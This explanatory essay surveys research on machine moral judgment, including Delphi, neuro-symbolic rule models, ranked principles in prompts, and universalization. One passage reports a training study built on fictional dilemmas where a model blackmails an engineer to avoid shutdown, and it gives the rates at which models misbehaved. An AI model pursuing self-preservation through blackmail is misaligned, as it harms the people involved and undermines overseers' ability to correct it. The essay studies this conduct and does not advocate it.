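The Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, a model trained to answer moral questions about everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that its public demonstration received more than four million queries. Delphi was trained on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated white Americans recruited online.

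In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for starting from examples rather than rules. Machines have difficulty applying abstract rules to messy situations, and researchers who choose the rules have to rely on their own values. Delphi's verdicts matched people's on 92.8% of new examples from Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model of the time. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, so the language model it started from probably already contained most of what it needed.

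Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its verdict changes with the agent's goal, which a list of bad words could not achieve. But killing the bear is the means in both longer examples, so they do not show whether Delphi distinguishes means from side effects. High accuracy also does not show whether Delphi learned any consistent higher-level principles, which is the question *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) investigates.

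Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially when a description combines something terrible with a benefit, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version, which works in four steps:

1. A language model paraphrases the description, and a parser splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
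2. Delphi judges the original description, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Another learned model, COMET, lists what the event probably involves, such as its motives and effects. The program searches this list for terms that bear on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as the rules against killing and deceiving, and derives further judgments.
4. The program links judgments that conflict, looks for the set that keeps as many judgments and as few conflicts as possible, and takes a majority vote within that set.

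In this design, Gert's rules count in a weighted vote but have no veto. Delphi's judgment of the original description has a weight of 3 and each judgment from a written rule has a weight of 1, so one conflicting rule cannot outweigh Delphi's judgment, but four can. Like the veto, the written rules depend on a learned model to detect whether an event involves killing or deceiving.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public demonstration and 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank. That is a modest gain for the added complexity, though users can also see which judgments led to the result.

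The hybrid does not have a moral grammar in Mikhail's sense. The parser separates "shooting a bear" from "save your child", but does not record whether the rescue depends on the shooting. Any sensitivity to that dependence has to come mainly from Delphi's judgment of the whole description. Jiang and colleagues mention double effect as one rule that psychologists have proposed, but write that the rules behind human moral judgment are "still largely mysterious" and that no theory claims to list them all. They chose Gert's rules to show that the method works, without endorsing them.

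### Explicit rules with a learned parser

Other researchers use the learned part to describe the situation and an explicit model to reach the verdict. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) takes this approach to cases about breaking rules. Sydney Levine had tested act trees with Mikhail and also worked on Delphi.

The cases came from *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which presents 148 short stories about jumping queues, damaging a neighbour's property, and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. For example, 88% of people said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may jump the queue at a deli, but only 5% said that an airline passenger whose flight leaves in three hours may jump the queue.

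In one of the property stories, a stranger offers Hank a thousand dollars to break all his neighbour's windows. GPT-4 estimates what the damage would cost to repair, and a formula from an earlier study predicts the share of people who would accept the act:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here γ sets how sharply verdicts change with the amounts, and β sets how much the neighbour's loss counts against the offer. The formula is simple, and anyone who disagrees with the prediction can check whether the estimate or the formula is wrong.

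Kwon and colleagues compared several versions by F1 score, which is high if a model finds most of the acceptable violations without accepting many others. They also measured the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who approved:

| Method | F1 score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step moral questions | 67.0 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 describes, explicit model judges | 84.3 | 0.11 |
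| People describe, explicit model judges | 88.3 | 0.08 |

The explicit model improved little on GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, given that GPT-4's score varied by about four points when the researchers reworded the prompt. It predicted the degree of approval much better, though some of that advantage probably comes from fitting models to people's answers. Using people's descriptions instead of GPT-4's added another four points, which suggests the parser still limited the model.

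Jin and colleagues wrote the step-by-step questions to make a language model reason about a rule's purpose and who gains and loses. The questions had helped an older model, but they made GPT-4 perform worse. So a principle that works in an explicit model may not help a language model that only reads it.

This design doesn't fit the usual split between intuition and principle, because its learned part plays no role in deciding the verdict. Its main limitation is coverage. Kwon and colleagues note that most moral situations have no explicit model yet, and that nobody knows how to make a program choose the right model. A moral grammar that covered a wide range of acts would help, even if its rules were only approximately right.

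An explicit model of moral judgment can be learned from data instead of written by a theorist. *Morality is Contextual* collected the judgments of 101 people on 300 scenarios. Its program groups scenarios that people judged similarly, and a language model lists features that the scenarios in a group share, such as an armed attacker. The program then learns how much weight to give each feature. Its predictions matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time. Language models that answered directly matched it about 30% of the time, roughly what guessing among the three possible answers would give. People can read the learned weights, so learned principles are not always hidden.

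### Principles in the prompt and in training

Designers can also tell a language model which principles to apply. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly small models 90 dilemmas with and without a ranked list of rules. One list for the Footbridge dilemma ranked avoiding direct physical harm to people first and minimising the number of people harmed second.

Without a list, nine of the ten models prioritized avoiding direct harm over reducing total harm. This default may partly reflect refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as doing nothing. All the models changed their answers to some extent when given a list, but several did not consistently follow rankings such as humans over animals. They were better at obeying flat prohibitions than at comparing amounts of harm.

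Singh and colleagues call a model "value-coincident" if it matches a set of principles only because its default answers happen to agree with them. The veto had the same problem in Footbridge. To find out whether a written principle has any effect, researchers have to choose cases where it conflicts with what the model would do without it.

Training can build principles into the model itself. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long statement of how its Claude models should behave, plays a "crucial role" in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from examples of good behaviour or from the reasons for it. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.

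An older Claude model misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the tests, in which it advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This worked about as well with a small fraction of the text. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

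Reasons may help because a single good action is compatible with many principles. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a rule against blackmail, a rule against harming employees, or a habit of doing nothing. A stated reason rules out most of these. If so, reasons would fill the kind of gap that nativists see in the evidence children learn from.

These results show that a written principle can become part of a learned judge, so the learned and written parts of a machine need not be separate. They do not show that the model's behaviour comes from the principles. The examples with reasons may have been better in other ways, and the training could have changed the model's general character instead of teaching it particular rules. But the advice looked so unlike the tests that the model must have learned something fairly general. Kutasov and colleagues also found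 that training directly on cases like the tests improved test scores without improving the model's behaviour in broader audits.

### Why keep a written list

The best defence of the written layer is that people can read a written principle, argue about it and change it, which they cannot easily do with a trained network or with their own unconscious rules. This defence does not depend on how human intuition works.

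A judge trained on people's verdicts would probably treat personal force as making a killing worse, but hardly anyone would write down the principle that killing with your own muscles is worse than killing with a switch. When the trained judge and a written list of principles disagree about such a case, people have a reason to ask whether the intuition deserves any weight. A designer who removed the list because intuition already follows rules would lose this way of catching bad unconscious rules.

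Jiang and colleagues found a more serious example in Delphi. They tested it on statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi denied a right in 1.3% of all cases but in about 6% of those about social class. Checking its answers against a list that gave everyone the same rights would have exposed these errors. The researchers cite Rawls's later view that moral theory has to "work from both ends", so that principles and considered verdicts can correct each other. Rawls, who proposed the linguistic analogy, did not think that describing people's sense of justice was enough.

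Written lists of rules have well-known gaps. Seo and Thorson borrow an example from the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her children a list of rules before a dinner party and then found that they had eaten the flowers on the table, which she had not thought to forbid. A learned judge can help in such cases because it gives a verdict on almost any action.

Publishing the list is also not enough to make the machine inspectable. In the veto example, everyone could read the rule, but the machine's behaviour depended on labels that nobody saw. An inspectable hybrid would have to show what it labelled as the harm and the goal, and why it labelled one as depending on the other. A theory of moral grammar could help a great deal with this, because an act tree records these things.

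### Rules as approximations to agreement

Levine and colleagues have proposed another relation between intuition and principle. On their view, moral thinking aims at what the people affected would agree to. Working that out each time takes too long, so people mostly rely on rules that approximate it. When a rule works badly or no rule exists, they can reason directly about what everyone could accept.

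Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied one way of doing this, which is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. In their main example, 20 holidaymakers are fishing a lake sustainably when a more powerful hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the new hook, and none of the others who are interested will actually use it.

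John alone will do no harm, and nobody has made a rule against the hook. A theory based on outcomes or on existing rules should therefore give the same verdict on John however many other people are interested. Levine and colleagues predicted that people would be more likely to condemn him if many others were interested, and their model makes the prediction exact:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

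P is the probability that someone judges the act acceptable, U(0) is how well things go if nobody does it, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people do. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between U(0) and U(n) affects P, and β sets P when there is no difference. With τ = 1 and β = −2, for example, P is about 0.88 if only two people are interested, because U(2) is about the same as U(0). If ten are interested and the collapse of the fish stock puts U(10) 5 units below U(0), P falls to about 0.05.

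The model counts only the people interested in doing something. Otherwise it would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, since society would collapse if everybody became one. If everyone felt free to become a dentist, few would, and no harm would follow.

The experiments supported the prediction and counted against the rival models. When asked why such acts are wrong, people accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation in 77% of responses, but accepted harm to someone as an explanation in only 20%. The researchers also found evidence of this reasoning in children. They do not claim it is the only or main way people make moral judgments, and it explains little about robbery, which is wrong however many people want to do it.

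The summer camp stories also suggest that people consider the purpose behind a rule. The camp bans cannonballing, in some versions to protect children's artwork from splashes and in others to keep the noise down. When the ban was about noise, 70% of people said a girl being attacked by a bee could cannonball into the pool. When it was meant to protect the art, only 32% excused a small girl who made little noise but a big splash. Nobody has an innate rule about cannonballing, and people had learned of this one moments earlier, yet they still knew roughly when to allow exceptions.

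If rules are approximations, an absolute veto on harm as a means is a mistake. Like Mikhail's model, it would forbid bruising a bystander to reach the emergency brake. His model does let hypothetical consent excuse a battery, and an agreement-based theory bases morality as a whole on that kind of reasoning.

The trolley cases are awkward for this theory, though. Suppose six people do not know which of them will be alone and which will be among the five. Each has a five in six chance of dying if nobody acts and a one in six chance if someone does. These odds are the same in Switch and Footbridge, so the six should agree in advance to the sacrifice in both. Yet most people accept it only in Switch. A defender can borrow Greene's explanation and treat the verdict on Footbridge as a side effect of mental shortcuts.

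In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) present a mathematical framework in which an agent with limited resources has to choose between considering more people and tracing consequences further. They treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for different situations, not as rival accounts of moral truth. They infer that a machine that copies people's verdicts may also copy the limits of human memory and attention. The framework is theoretical and does not show that any particular verdict, such as the one on Footbridge, comes from such a limit.

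Kwon and colleagues found a small version of this problem when they gave the fishing story to GPT-4. Alone, it correctly predicted whether people would approve only 50% of the time. When it estimated the consequences and the formula from Levine and colleagues turned those estimates into a verdict, every prediction was right. But the predicted degree of approval was less accurate than when people supplied the estimates, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.06. GPT-4 had calculated the effect on the fish correctly, while people had expected things to get worse as the number of users approached the threshold, before any harm would occur. A designer would have to build that error into the machine to match people's verdicts, or accept that a machine that reasons as people do, but from accurate facts, will sometimes disagree with them.
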